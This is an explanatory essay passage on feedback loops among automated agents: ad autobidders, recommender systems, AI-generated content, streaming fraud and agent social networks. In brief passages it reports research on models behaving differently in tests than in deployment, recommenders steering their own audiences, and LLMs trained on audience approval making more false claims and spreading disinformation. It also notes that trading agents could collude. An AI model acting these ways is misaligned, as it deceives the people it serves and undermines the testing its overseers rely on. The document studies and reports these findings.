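Central bankers have become more concerned about these agents over the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In *Principals and Agents*, a Bank of England speech on 11 November 2026, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee's November assessment raised similar concerns about agents at different institutions reacting to the same information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

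Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, had explained the concern in a June speech to central bankers, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that agents which respond in similar ways to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. The Bank is working with the BIS and Germany's central bank on simulations to find out which design features lead agents to herd. Breeden also cited evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. If trading agents are built on such models, Goldstein's argument that simulated results carry over is much weaker, though it may still hold for a simple table of payoffs.

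Breeden was describing a possible future, and said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. According to St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have an obvious interest in that forecast, but it doesn't contradict the Bank's warning about what would happen if such agents became common. It also offers no reassurance about funds that promise a multiple of the daily move or shops that copy each other's prices, because simple arithmetic is enough to create either feedback loop.

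## If the target is return on advertising spend

A shop whose software copies a rival's price knows that it is following a rival, but an advertiser who asks for $4 of sales per dollar of advertising sees only its own sales and spending. In many advertising auctions, a rival's bid determines what the advertiser pays, and another program usually sets that bid. *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes bidding programs as almost universal on established advertising platforms.

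### Auctions, budgets and return targets

When someone loads a page or runs a search, the platform auctions the advertising space. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so an advertiser that bids $3 against a $2 bid wins and pays $2. The winner's bid has no effect on the price it pays.

Few advertisers bid by hand. Most use an *autobidder*, a program that bids in each auction to meet a budget, such as $1,000 a day, or a return target. A *return-on-spend target* sets the value required per dollar spent, such as $4 of sales, and the program buys as much advertising as it can without letting the return fall below that level. According to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by Google researchers (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), advertisers can also set the target as an average cost per sale or sign-up, which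 works in the same way.

*Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) suggests why return targets are so popular. An advertiser can check the return from two totals and compare it across search, television and print, and companies tend to judge their marketing departments by such figures. These reasons apply whether or not rivals can affect the return.

To use a return target, the program predicts the sales from each ad and calculates a break-even price, the price at which the ad would exactly meet the target. With a target of 4, an ad expected to bring $8 of sales has a break-even price of $2. The program then bids the break-even price times a *multiplier* that is the same for every ad.

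With a multiplier of 1, the program never pays more than the break-even price for an ad and often pays less. When it pays less, it can buy other ads at a loss and still meet the target. In one of Paes Leme and colleagues' examples, the program pays 7 for ads with a total break-even price of 8 when the multiplier is 1. If the multiplier is raised to 7/6, the program also wins an ad that costs 8 and has a break-even price of 7. The total cost and total break-even price are then both 15, so the return exactly meets the target.

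A budget usually pushes bids down instead. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bidder that values every ad at $5 and has $10 to spend. If it bids $5, it wins six ads and runs out of money, but if it bids $2, it misses the expensive ads and wins seven.

### Two shops and two ads

Suppose a tent shop and a boot shop each require $4 of sales per dollar spent on ads. In every round, the platform auctions one ad next to searches for tents and one next to searches for boots. Each shop's break-even price is $2 for the ad next to searches for its own product and $1 for the other.

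With both multipliers at 1, the tent shop wins the tent ad and pays the boot shop's bid of $1. It gets $8 of sales per dollar, twice its target, so its program raises its multiplier. This raises the price of the boot ad, where the tent shop is the second-highest bidder, but doesn't change what the tent shop pays. The boot shop's program raises the price of the tent ad in the same way. When both multipliers reach 2, each shop pays $2 for the ad it used to get for $1. Both shops now exactly meet their targets, but neither has made an extra sale, and the platform's income has doubled.

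The return is therefore a jointly produced quantity, because the rival's program controls the cost. (The sales figure can also go wrong, for example through fake clicks, but this loop doesn't need that.)

A common form of the update rule is

new multiplier = old multiplier × e^(η × slack)

where slack is the total break-even price of the ads won minus what they cost. Slack is positive when the return exceeds the target and negative when it falls short. The step size, η, sets how strongly the program reacts. With η = 0.2 and a slack of $1, the multiplier rises by a factor of e^0.2, or about 22%.

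While both shops have the same multiplier, *m*, each wins its own ad for *m* dollars, so the slack is 2 − *m*. The table shows *m* for three step sizes.

| Round | η = 0.2 | η = 1.0986 | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 3.00 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 3.00 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 1.83 | 3.00 | 1.44 |
| 6 | 1.89 | 1.00 | 3.34 |
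| 7 | 1.93 | 3.00 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 1.96 | 1.00 | 4.60 |

Near 2, each round multiplies the remaining gap by about 1 − 2η. The gap shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so η must be below 1. When η is 0.2, the factor is 0.6, but when η is 1.5, the factor is −2 and the programs overshoot by twice the original error.

In the middle column, each shop pays $1 in one round and $3 in the next. It gets $16 of sales for every $4 it spends, so a weekly report would show the target met exactly, even though the bids triple and fall back every two rounds. The multiplier accumulates past slack, so as long as it stays within fixed limits above zero, the average slack must shrink towards zero. Average return is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of swing.

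With η = 1.5, the multipliers follow no visible pattern, and a small change in the starting value leads to much larger differences later. If both shops start at 1.01 instead of 1.00, their multiplier is 0.73 instead of 0.45 in round 7, and 4.11 instead of 2.84 in round 11.

A program with only a return target has no reason to use a multiplier below 1, because it would miss ads that cost less than break-even. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) analyse this same example in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* and note that a floor of 1 removes the chaos and leaves a two-round cycle. But with η = 1.5, the multiplier alternates between 1 and 4.48. Each shop then pays $5.48 every two rounds for ads with a total break-even price of $4, so its return is 27% below target. This happens because the floor erases part of the record that kept the average on target.

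### When budget-limited bidders settle

The best-known convergence result is for bidders with budgets. In *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets*, Balseiro and Gur (2019) studied bidders who raise their bids after spending less than their average budget per auction and lower them after spending more. They proved that, under certain conditions, bids converge when every bidder does this. They also showed that when there are many auctions and many competitors, no bidder gains much by switching to another strategy.

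The main condition, as Aggarwal and colleagues summarise it, is that the bidders' expected spending is *strongly monotone*. Roughly, this means that if each bidder's change in bid level is multiplied by the resulting change in its spending, the products must add up to at least a fixed positive multiple of the squared size of the whole change in bid levels. This must hold for any change in the bid levels. Each bidder's own bid therefore has to affect its spending strongly enough to outweigh the effects of rivals' bids.

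The two shops fail this test. If the tent shop's multiplier rises by 0.1 and the boot shop's falls by 0.1, the tent shop pays 10 cents less and the boot shop pays 10 cents more. For each shop, the change in multiplier times the change in payment is negative.

Budget-limited bidders can also fail to settle. Conitzer and colleagues found a market with three bidders and six ads in which the bidders cycle forever if each keeps switching to its best multiplier given the others' latest ones. They also showed a market can have several resting points, although this was very rare in the markets they generated at random.

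### Lock-out and lasting cycles

The multipliers in the table settled at 2 when the steps were small, but only because the two shops started with equal multipliers. Paes Leme and colleagues studied the same two bidders with continuous adjustment, which has no steps to overshoot, and found that even a slight difference between the multipliers grows.

Suppose the tent shop's multiplier starts at 1.2 and the boot shop's at 1, with η = 0.2. The boot shop faces the higher price, so its multiplier rises more slowly. This keeps the tent shop's price low, so the tent shop's multiplier rises even faster. After five rounds, the multipliers are 2.55 and 1.31. In the next round, the tent shop outbids the boot shop for the boot ad as well. The boot shop's multiplier eventually falls towards 1, and the tent shop ends up buying both ads for $3, the price at which it breaks even on the pair.

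If the boot shop had started ahead, it would have taken both ads instead. The losing shop stays out because it spends nothing, so its slack is zero and its program has no shortfall to correct. The tent shop's report again shows the target met. The ads' break-even prices for the shop that wins them now total $3 instead of $4, because the tent shop won the boot ad and can make less use of it than the boot shop can.

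Paes Leme and colleagues proved that two bidders always settle in a smoothed version of the model with many small ads, as long as the multipliers stay bounded. Three bidders may not settle. We can add a shop that sells sleeping bags, with an ad next to searches for them. The tent shop is now the second bidder for the boot ad, the boot shop for the sleeping-bag ad, and the sleeping-bag shop for the tent ad.

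If the tent shop's multiplier rises, the boot shop pays more and its multiplier falls. The sleeping-bag shop then pays less, and its multiplier rises. That makes the tent ad more expensive, so the tent shop's multiplier falls, and the sequence repeats with every direction reversed. In the simulations, the bids kept cycling this way indefinitely, and different starting points led to the same cycle.

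The number of bidders in the ring matters because their reactions multiply, as they did for the Amazon pricing bots. Here each reaction is negative, so when one bidder raises its multiplier, the next lowers its own. With an even number of bidders, a rise comes back around to the first bidder as a further rise, which locks some bidders in and others out, while with an odd number it comes back as a fall. Rings of four therefore locked into alternating high and low multipliers, and rings of five cycled. When Paes Leme and colleagues linked several rings of three, the bids followed patterns that never exactly repeated.

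They also proved that bidders with return targets can reproduce any linear dynamical system, including those that oscillate forever, so the cycles are not specific to one simulation. No single shop could find the cause in its own settings, because the cycle depends on which shops compete for which ads.

### Chaos without large steps

The table's third column looks chaotic, and Anagnostides and colleagues proved that this example is chaotic when η is about 1.61 or more. The result is fragile because the proof requires both bidders to start with equal multipliers. They also found an example with only one autobidder, which faces many ads with different *reserve prices* (minimum prices set by the seller). With large steps, its multiplier becomes chaotic, and the average value and revenue fall well below their stable levels. In the two-shop example, both averages stay at $4 even under chaos.

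These results depend on large steps because the program behaves erratically only if it overshoots. In the continuous version, the programs adjust constantly by tiny amounts and can't overshoot, but Anagnostides and colleagues showed that chaos can still arise from the pattern of who sets whose price. Shorter steps would only make the programs follow the chaotic path more closely.

Their method was to make bidders imitate Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit whose voltages and current can vary forever without repeating. Three changing quantities describe the circuit. Each pushes some of the others up or down, and one of them also affects itself through a component whose response follows a bent line rather than a straight one. Anagnostides and colleagues represent each quantity by one bidder's multiplier, and then choose ads and prices that reproduce each influence:

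- **A downward push.** They add an ad that one bidder always wins while another sets its price. When the price-setter's multiplier rises, the winner has less slack, which pushes its multiplier down. The value of the ad sets the strength of the push.
- **An upward push.** Competition on its own produces only downward pushes here, so they add a helper bidder whose multiplier stays close to 3 minus the original's. When the original rises, the helper falls, and any ad whose price the helper sets becomes cheaper.
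- **The bent line.** They add many small ads with different reserve prices. As a bidder's multiplier rises, it wins more of these at a loss. The number of ads at each price determines how quickly its slack falls.

They proved that such a market can match the circuit's equations as closely as anyone wants. Even a close match could in principle lose the chaos, so the proof doesn't quite settle whether the market is chaotic, and their evidence on this point is numerical. In one simulation, small differences grew at a rate that would double them about every five units of the model's time. They also checked by simulation that the market kept the geometric property behind an earlier computer-assisted proof of chaos in the circuit.

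Nobody, including the person setting a return target, could forecast bids in such a market far ahead, even if they had every program's code, because a tiny measurement error would eventually change the forecast completely.

### How much value survives

Advertising can retain much of its value even when bids are erratic. Gaitonde and colleagues measure performance by *liquid welfare*, the most that advertisers would be willing to pay for the ads they receive. For an advertiser with a budget and a return target, this is its budget or the total break-even price of its ads, whichever is lower. They proved that if every bidder adjusts its bids in small steps to fit its budget, expected liquid welfare over the whole run is at least about half of the best possible, whether or not the bids settle.

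*Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) extends this to bidders with both budgets and return targets. Its program keeps one multiplier for each constraint and bids the lower of the two resulting amounts. The guarantee requires that all bidders run this program with small steps and that the values of the ads in each round come from a fixed probability distribution. Even then, the guarantee allows for an error that becomes negligible over many auctions.

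The argument for one half is fairly simple. If a bidder loses an ad while bidding at least its break-even price, the winner must have paid at least that much. The value lost by giving ads to the wrong bidders is therefore at most what the winners paid. The winners pay no more in total than their ads are worth to them, so the lost value can't exceed the value obtained. A bidder bids below break-even only because of its budget. Over such a period it spends close to its full allowance, so it already contributes about as much liquid welfare as it can.

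The worst outcome at a resting point is also close to half the possible value. If each shop's break-even price were $100 for its own ad and $1 for the other, a shop that took both would get $101 of value, compared with $200 in total if each shop took its own.

All this protects the total but does little to protect any one advertiser. In the earlier example, the market keeps 75% of the best total while the boot shop gets nothing. Liquid welfare also doesn't measure how much of the value advertisers keep. As Aggarwal and colleagues point out, it equals the platform's revenue when every advertiser is at the limit of its budget or target. An outcome where two shops pay $2 for ads they could have bought for $1 therefore gets a perfect score.

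Lucier and colleagues give each advertiser some protection with a program that never exceeds its budget or ends the run below its return target, whatever its rivals do. They also limit how much value the program can lose compared with a sequence of bids that satisfies the constraints on average in each round, but they acknowledge that this limit is not very informative when rivals are learning too. In their simulations, bids did not always settle, but the programs still performed well compared with the best fixed multiplier.

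### Evidence from real platforms

Researchers designed the cycling and chaotic markets to show what could happen. Paes Leme and colleagues all worked at Google, as did some of Anagnostides's colleagues, but neither paper reports cycles in a live auction. Both assume that programs know the value of every ad and that these values stay fixed. On a real platform, predictions are noisy and advertisers come and go, which might break up a cycle or keep pushing bidders away from a resting point they would otherwise reach.

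Some evidence suggests that the bidders in these models are realistic. Aggarwal and colleagues cite an empirical study that found that some buyers in online advertising markets behave as if they had return targets.

In the closest test, Gaitonde and colleagues built a simulated market from Microsoft Bing's auction and campaign records and had all the bidders learn at once. Each bidder's average shortfall per auction, measured against its best fixed multiplier, shrank as the auctions went on. Conitzer and colleagues, most of whom worked at Facebook, ran a similar test on small markets modelled on real auctions. The bidders came close to an equilibrium, and did better when they started from multipliers calculated in advance. Both tests are encouraging for programs with budgets, but neither shows how programs with return targets behave in a live market.

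A platform could look for cycles directly, because it can record every multiplier. An advertiser can check whether its hourly cost per sale swings while the weekly average stays on target. Demand also varies over the day, so swings that don't follow the usual daily pattern are better evidence of a cycle.

### What an advertiser or platform can choose

**Step size.** The platform normally sets the step size, since it usually runs the autobidder. Lucier and colleagues' guarantee requires a step size roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of auctions, which suggests about 0.01 for 10,000 auctions. Small steps prevent overshooting, but they make the program slow to respond when demand really changes. With η = 0.01, the two shops would take nearly 200 rounds to get as close to 2 as they did in eight rounds with η = 0.2. Small steps also don't prevent lock-out or the three-shop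 cycle.

A program that wins nothing meets its return target by default. A rule based on a budget instead would raise the program's bid because it has underspent, which brings it back into the auction. *Robust Temporal Guarantees in Budgeted Sequential Auctions* (Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple rule of this kind. After each auction, the program subtracts what it just paid from its average budget per auction, multiplies the result by η, and adds that to its bid.

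They proved that a bidder with a quarter of the money in the market wins at least 2,200 of 10,000 auctions, no matter how its rivals bid within their budgets. If everyone uses the rule in auctions where winners pay their own bids, the bids settle into a narrow range and each bidder's wins are spread evenly over time. The result assumes that every win is worth the same, which is rarely true of ads.

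A budget also doesn't stop an advertiser from overpaying, because the program still spends all the money if the sales from each ad halve. It is sensible to add a maximum bid for any single ad, since rivals can't change that limit either.

**Auction format.** In a *first-price auction*, the winner pays its own bid, so a program with a multiplier of 1.25 pays 25% more than break-even for every ad it wins. Its return depends only on its own multiplier, and the target is no longer reflexive. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that in the smoothed model every multiplier converges to 1, whichever bidders compete for which ads. They also took one market where bids cycled under second-price rules and simulated it with mixtures of the two formats. The bids settled once the winner's own bid made up about 15% of the price.

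Many auctions are already first-price. Google's ad exchange switched in 2019, so the second-price cycles don't carry over directly to it. But the proof covers only programs that use the same multiplier for every ad. In a first-price auction, a program can often do better by bidding further below break-even where competition is weak. To do that, it has to predict rivals' bids, and its return depends on them again.

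## If the target is engagement

Many sites use engagement, such as clicks, plays and likes, to decide what to show. A sale usually needs somebody to pay, but a program can produce engagement at almost no cost. A *recommender*, the program that picks items for each user, promotes whatever attracts clicks. Content-making agents produce more of what it promotes, and automated accounts click on some of it. The recommender then learns from those clicks as if they came from people.

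Suppose a site makes 10,000 recommendations a day, divided between two songs in proportion to the previous day's clicks. People like the songs equally and click on a tenth of what they are shown, so each song gets 500 clicks a day. A program then starts adding 100 clicks a day to song A. Song A now has 600 of the 1,100 clicks, so it gets 55% of the next day's recommendations. More people click on it as a result, and the program adds another 100. After ten days A has 81% of the recommendations, and it eventually gets nearly all of them.

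The program that adds clicks never reacts to anything. The feedback comes from the recommender, because 1,000 of the 1,100 clicks it learns from each day depend on its own earlier choices. The loop gain is 1,000 ÷ 1,100, or 0.91, so the loop settles, but by then the recommender no longer recommends song B. People still click 1,000 times a day and like both songs equally. Real recommenders usually estimate each person's chance of clicking, so the figures would differ.

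Some parts of this loop have much better evidence than others. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) cites research showing that users tend to follow recommendations, and that musicians have changed the length and structure of songs to suit Spotify's algorithm and payments. Criminal cases have established that people run fake accounts on a huge scale. The evidence that content-making agents adapt to an audience comes mostly from simulations. The last step, in which a recommender learns from fake clicks, is the least documented. It is plausible, since a recommender that doesn't detect a bot will treat its clicks as a person's, but the fraud case described below shows only that fake plays earned money.

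### When creators make the same thing

Jagadeesan and colleagues study what creators will make when a recommender decides who sees it. Their model describes each user by a list of numbers, such as how much the user likes drama and comedy, and each item by how much of each it contains. To find an item's value to a user, the recommender multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. It then shows each user the item with the highest value, breaking ties at random.

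Each creator makes one item and earns a profit equal to the number of users who see it minus the cost of making it. If we draw an item as an arrow, with drama along one axis and comedy along the other, the arrow's length is the item's *quality* and its direction is its *genre*. The cost is the length raised to a power β of at least 1. A higher β makes it disproportionately expensive to do well on everything at once.

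With one user, two creators and β = 1, either creator can break a tie in quality and win the user by making a slightly better item. If they keep responding to each other's latest item, quality rises until it costs as much as the user is worth. One creator then gives up, the other cuts its quality to almost nothing, and the cycle repeats. The model therefore has no equilibrium in which each creator makes one particular item.

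It does have an equilibrium in which creators choose at random. In this example, each picks a quality uniformly between 0 and 1. An item of quality 0.7 costs 0.7 and beats the rival's 70% of the time, so the average profit is zero, as it is at every other quality. With ten creators, each wins a tenth of the time and spends a tenth of the user's value on average. The extra creators don't add any attention, and together the ten still spend everything they earn.

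With several users, creators must also choose a genre. Suppose one user cares only about drama and another only about comedy. A pure drama worth 1 to the first user costs 1. A film worth 1 to each user has an arrow of length √2, so it costs 1.68 if β is 1.5, but 4 if β is 4. Winning both users with one film is worth 2, so the mixed film is the better deal when β is below 2, and a specialised film is better when β is above 2.

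For two equally large groups of users, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the switch happens at

β* = 2 / (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two groups' tastes, and the cost is based on ordinary arrow length. Below β*, all creators choose the same genre and differ only in quality. Above it, they make different genres. For tastes at 90°, as in the film example, the threshold is 2. At 60° it is 4, and it grows without limit as the groups' tastes converge. The number of creators doesn't affect it, so adding more of them wouldn't make a uniform site more varied.

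Creators who specialise in this model still mix genres. With two creators and tastes at 90°, each creator picks a random blend of, say, drama and comedy, and half the time that blend is within 15° of an even mixture. Specialising also makes creators better off. At β = 4, on average, each spends 0.5 to reach one user and keeps 0.5 as profit, whereas creators who all choose the same genre make no profit.

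Jagadeesan and colleagues also applied the model to 100,000 film ratings from 943 users of the website MovieLens. They found that specialisation became more likely when the recommender described tastes with more numbers, so a platform's design affects the variety of its content. When all creators chose the same genre, that genre leaned towards whatever was cheapest to produce. These calculations show what the model implies for realistic tastes, but they don't test whether real filmmakers behave this way.

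Content-making agents could make content more uniform if they make it easy to combine many qualities in one item. In the extreme case, where the effort of producing an item depends only on its strongest quality, the model always has an equilibrium with a single genre, however high β is. Whether language models have changed production effort in this way is an open question. The model also assumes that the recommender has exact information about every user's tastes and that those tastes never change.

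### When the recommender changes its audience

A recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by steering, in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's sense, for example by driving away the users whose clicks are hardest to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) investigates when learning programs do this. The paper calls an incentive *hidden* if a program behaves as if the incentive weren't there. For instance, a program that learns only from the latest click can't connect today's recommendation with next month's audience.

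The first tests were very simple, so that an incentive would be easy to spot. In one, a program plays repeated rounds against its own previous choice, cooperating or defecting each time. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now but raises it by a full point in the next round. A program built to maximize only its score in the current round should always defect, so if it cooperates, it is responding to the incentive to influence its own future.

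Programs trained the ordinary way almost always passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a program in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and slightly changes the learning settings. With large populations, the programs often started to cooperate with their future selves. Each copy was still trained only for immediate reward, but copies whose earlier actions had raised their later rewards scored higher at selection time.

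This happened even with selection after every round. A program that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it is already getting the benefit. Q-learning, the method used by the trading programs Goldstein describes, could fall into the same trap without any selection. In three of five runs shown, it cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time.

The third experiment simulated a news site. Whenever the recommender put an article at the top, the current user's type became more interested in the article's topic. Users of that type also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interested them, so the audience would have changed under any recommender. Selection made accuracy rise faster, but it also made interests and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The extra change appeared only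 among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, so a weak prototype might not show it.

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that makes its users more predictable then passes the benefit on to the next learner, and selection no longer favours it. This reduced the problem to near-normal levels in most of the simple tests, but it did not work well on the simulated news site. It is therefore hard to recommend for a real one. (There are also training methods that try to remove the incentive to influence users, which belong with the choice of objective.)

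A company that tries several recommenders on live users and keeps the one with the best score is doing a similar selection by hand. This selection could favour versions that change their audience, even if each version's only objective is to predict the next click. The simulation also leaves out bots. A bot with a fixed clicking pattern is easier to predict than a person, so a recommender's accuracy could improve as bots replaced people.

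### Language models trained to win an audience

Content-making agents can also learn directly from an audience's reactions. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks:

- **Sales:** write a pitch for an electronics product, based on its Amazon description.
- **Elections:** write a campaign statement for a candidate, based on the candidate's biography.
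- **Social media:** write a post about a news event, based on a CNN or Daily Mail article.

For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, then simulated 20 audience members with different biographies, who each commented on the messages and picked one. In *rejection fine-tuning*, El and Zou trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. In *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments, to help it learn which parts of a message had worked.

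They then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new cases per task. GPT-4o checked the messages for problems such as product claims that didn't match the description. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Wins against original version | Type of problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | False product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
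| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | False product claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models were instructed to stay truthful, but one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Both models also used more populist language in the election statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in the social media posts.

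The best-known figures from the study make the effect look larger and more uniform than it was. The abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. That was Qwen's increase, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, while Llama's disinformation fell. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs gains from one training run with harms from another. For example, the run with the 6.3% sales gain increased false product claims by 5.7%, but the abstract quotes the 14.0% increase from a different run.

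Errors in the checks also matter when the rates are this low. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's judgments with human ones on 20 messages for each type of problem. The two sets of judgments mostly agreed, but GPT-4o missed four of the ten messages that encouraged unsafe behaviour. The sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent, which would be as high as most of the rates in the table.

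The biggest limitation is that the audiences were language models. A simulated customer never receives the case, so it can't discover that the case isn't silicone, return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up information, which might reduce the problem. A simulated audience may also favour text in a style like its own.

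The results also depended on how El and Zou simulated the audience. When they replaced the biographies with demographic details such as age and income, training still improved win rates, and false product claims and populism still increased, by an average of 18% and 19%. But disinformation in election statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The evidence that competition for approval can increase deception is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of the increase.

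El and Zou ran one test with people, using the sales pitches from Llama. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that the persuasion carried over to people, but it doesn't show how they would react after learning that a claim was false.

The experiment also covers only part of the loop, because each trained model competed against an unchanged opponent. The target is a share, so if two sellers both trained Llama this way, each would presumably go back to winning about half the customers, but both would make more false claims than before.

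### Plays with no listeners

In music streaming, the audience can be fake as well as the content. Between 2017 and 2024, Michael Smith, of North Carolina, used AI to generate hundreds of thousands of songs and bots to play them billions of times. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison that October, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million* reports that he agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64.

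In 2017, prosecutors say, Smith emailed himself a plan for 1,040 bots that would each play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, those 661,440 plays would earn $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year (Popular Science, *Man with AI song catalog ‘defrauds’ streaming services of $10 million*). The operation later grew to as many as 10,000 bot accounts at a time, according to Compton (2026), *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*. In one month of 2023, the bots produced 80.9 million plays, according to WSOC TV (2026), *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme*.

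Smith needed so many songs because a few with millions of plays each would have attracted attention. Spread evenly over 200,000 songs, 80.9 million plays a month is about 13 per song per day, so a reviewer looking for sudden hits would have found nothing odd. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes some US streaming royalties, played a key role in identifying the fraud, according to Music Business Worldwide.

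Fortune (2024), citing the indictment, reported that the money came from a pool that platforms must set aside for artists. If a pool of $1 million covers 200 million genuine plays, each play earns half a cent. Another 10 million fake plays would take nearly $48,000 from the pool and cut every genuine artist's pay by about 5%, even though people listened to their music as much as before.

Smith's bots count as outside input, like a wash-trading program on a timer, because nothing in the published case suggests that they responded to play counts. They also spread their plays across so many songs that recommenders probably had little reason to promote any one of them. Someone who wanted to influence a recommender would concentrate fake plays on a few songs.

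### Agents voting for agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there, much as people do on Reddit. The site soon reported over 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments (*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, 2026). Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters story that *Form Without Function* (2026) cites.

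*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which the top 10% of posts on Moltbook received 96.64% of all upvotes. If 1,000 posts shared 10,000 upvotes in that proportion, the top 100 would average about 97 each and the other 900 about 0.4.

Votes also seem to have influenced what the agents did next. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted each community's norms. If agents write more of what other agents upvote, they produce the upvote count together, with very little outside input. But the concentration of upvotes on a small number of posts doesn't prove that agents were copying each other's votes, since those posts might have been much better or more visible than the rest.

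It is also unclear how much of this activity came from agents acting on their own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a site where no human users take part in the interactions. But *Form Without Function* cites a report by the security company Wiz that calls Moltbook a social network any human can control. Agents' owners could also presumably tell them what to post. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) warns that the site's novelty and speed raise questions about the validity of research on it. These studies are therefore better evidence that agents respond to votes than of how a mature network of independent agents would behave.

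### What engagement can still show about people

The overall share of automated clicks is a poor guide to whether engagement is still useful for ranking, because automated clicks distort a ranking only if they favour some items over others. Suppose people click on one article 600 times and another 400 times. If crawlers add 500 clicks to each, half of all clicks are automated, but the first article still leads by 1,100 to 900. If a program instead adds just 201 clicks to the second article, the order reverses.

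There is also a theoretical case for competing over engagement. When all creators in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model choose the same genre, they choose the one that maximises the product of its values to all users. This is a compromise between serving users well in total and not neglecting any of them. It results from creators competing for recommendations, without anyone designing it. But it depends on the recommender having learned users' real tastes, and targeted fake clicks could distort what it learns.

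El and Zou's human test provides some direct evidence, because people also preferred the model's pitches even though it had learned only from simulated choices. Allowing for sampling error, the true preference rate is probably between 53% and 59%. If even simulated engagement can predict what people choose, real clicks should be at least as informative. But the participants were judging which description made them more likely to buy, and the same training had increased false claims. Engagement may therefore show what attracts people but not whether they are glad they clicked.

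A site can check how much its rankings depend on doubtful accounts by calculating them twice, once from all clicks and once from only the clicks of accounts it has good reason to believe belong to people. If the rankings differ substantially, the full count is unsafe as a target. A paid subscription isn't enough to show that an account belongs to a person. According to Popular Science, prosecutors alleged that Smith put his bots on discounted family plans and spent about $1.3 million funding the debit cards that paid for them.

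## If the target is rank

A site that counts clicks usually uses them to order a list, and an agent's owner may care only about the agent's place on it. With ten agents, the average place is 5.5 whatever they do. An agent can move up only if another moves down, and if all ten double their clicks, the order stays the same. Rank therefore can't grow without limit as trading volume can, but agents can keep increasing the effort they put into competing for it.

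A very small lead can also be valuable. Users of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) compare two anonymous answers from AI models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-placed model won only 58% of its comparisons with the twentieth. Consumers and investors still treat a high rank as a credible sign of quality.

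### A contest between two agents

Economists usually analyse such contests with a model from *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981), which concerns workers whose pay depends on rank. In a simple example with two agents, first place pays $1,000 and second place pays nothing. Each agent's result is its effort plus luck, and the difference between the two agents' luck is equally likely to be anything from −50 to 50. One more unit of effort then raises an agent's chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth $10.

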